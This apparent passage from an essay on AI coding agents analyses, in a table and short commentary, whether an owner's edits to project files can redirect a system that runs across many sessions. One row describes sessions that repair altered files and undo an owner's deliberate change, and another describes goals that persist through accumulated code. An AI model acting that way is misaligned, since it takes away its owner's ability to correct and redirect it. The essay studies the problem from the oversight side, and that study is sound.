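| Sessions follow the files and never defend them | The files supply the direction, and obedience is enough to explain it | An edit redirects the system if it covers every copy of the old goal |
| Sessions ignore the files | The direction comes from the weights, the prompt or a store in the harness | An edit does little, and the owner has to change one of those sources |
| Sessions repair altered files | Another source preserves the goal | An edit lasts only until the next repair, unless the owner also changes that source |
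| A small change grows | Each session's work strengthens the next one's reasons to continue | An early edit may be enough, but a later one has to deal with the code as well |

The experiments on conventions and commands mostly fit the first row, where the owner can redirect the system easily, but so can a mistaken note from an earlier session.

The second row applies only if the sessions actually read the files.

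The third row is worrying only if sessions undo a change when their context shows that the owner made it. Otherwise, repairs can protect the project from accidental damage. An owner who wants a new direction should state it in the instruction file, since an unexplained edit to the feature list can look like an error.

In the fourth row, restoring the original list may fail because the code written in the meantime still favours the other product. The owner would have to restore the whole machine to its state before the change, or tell the next session which features to remove. Otherwise those features could persist, as the inherited stocks did in Menon and colleagues' portfolio test.

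An owner should test the kind of change they care about, because a fresh agent might follow any naming convention in the instruction file and still restore the entries that make the product an archive.
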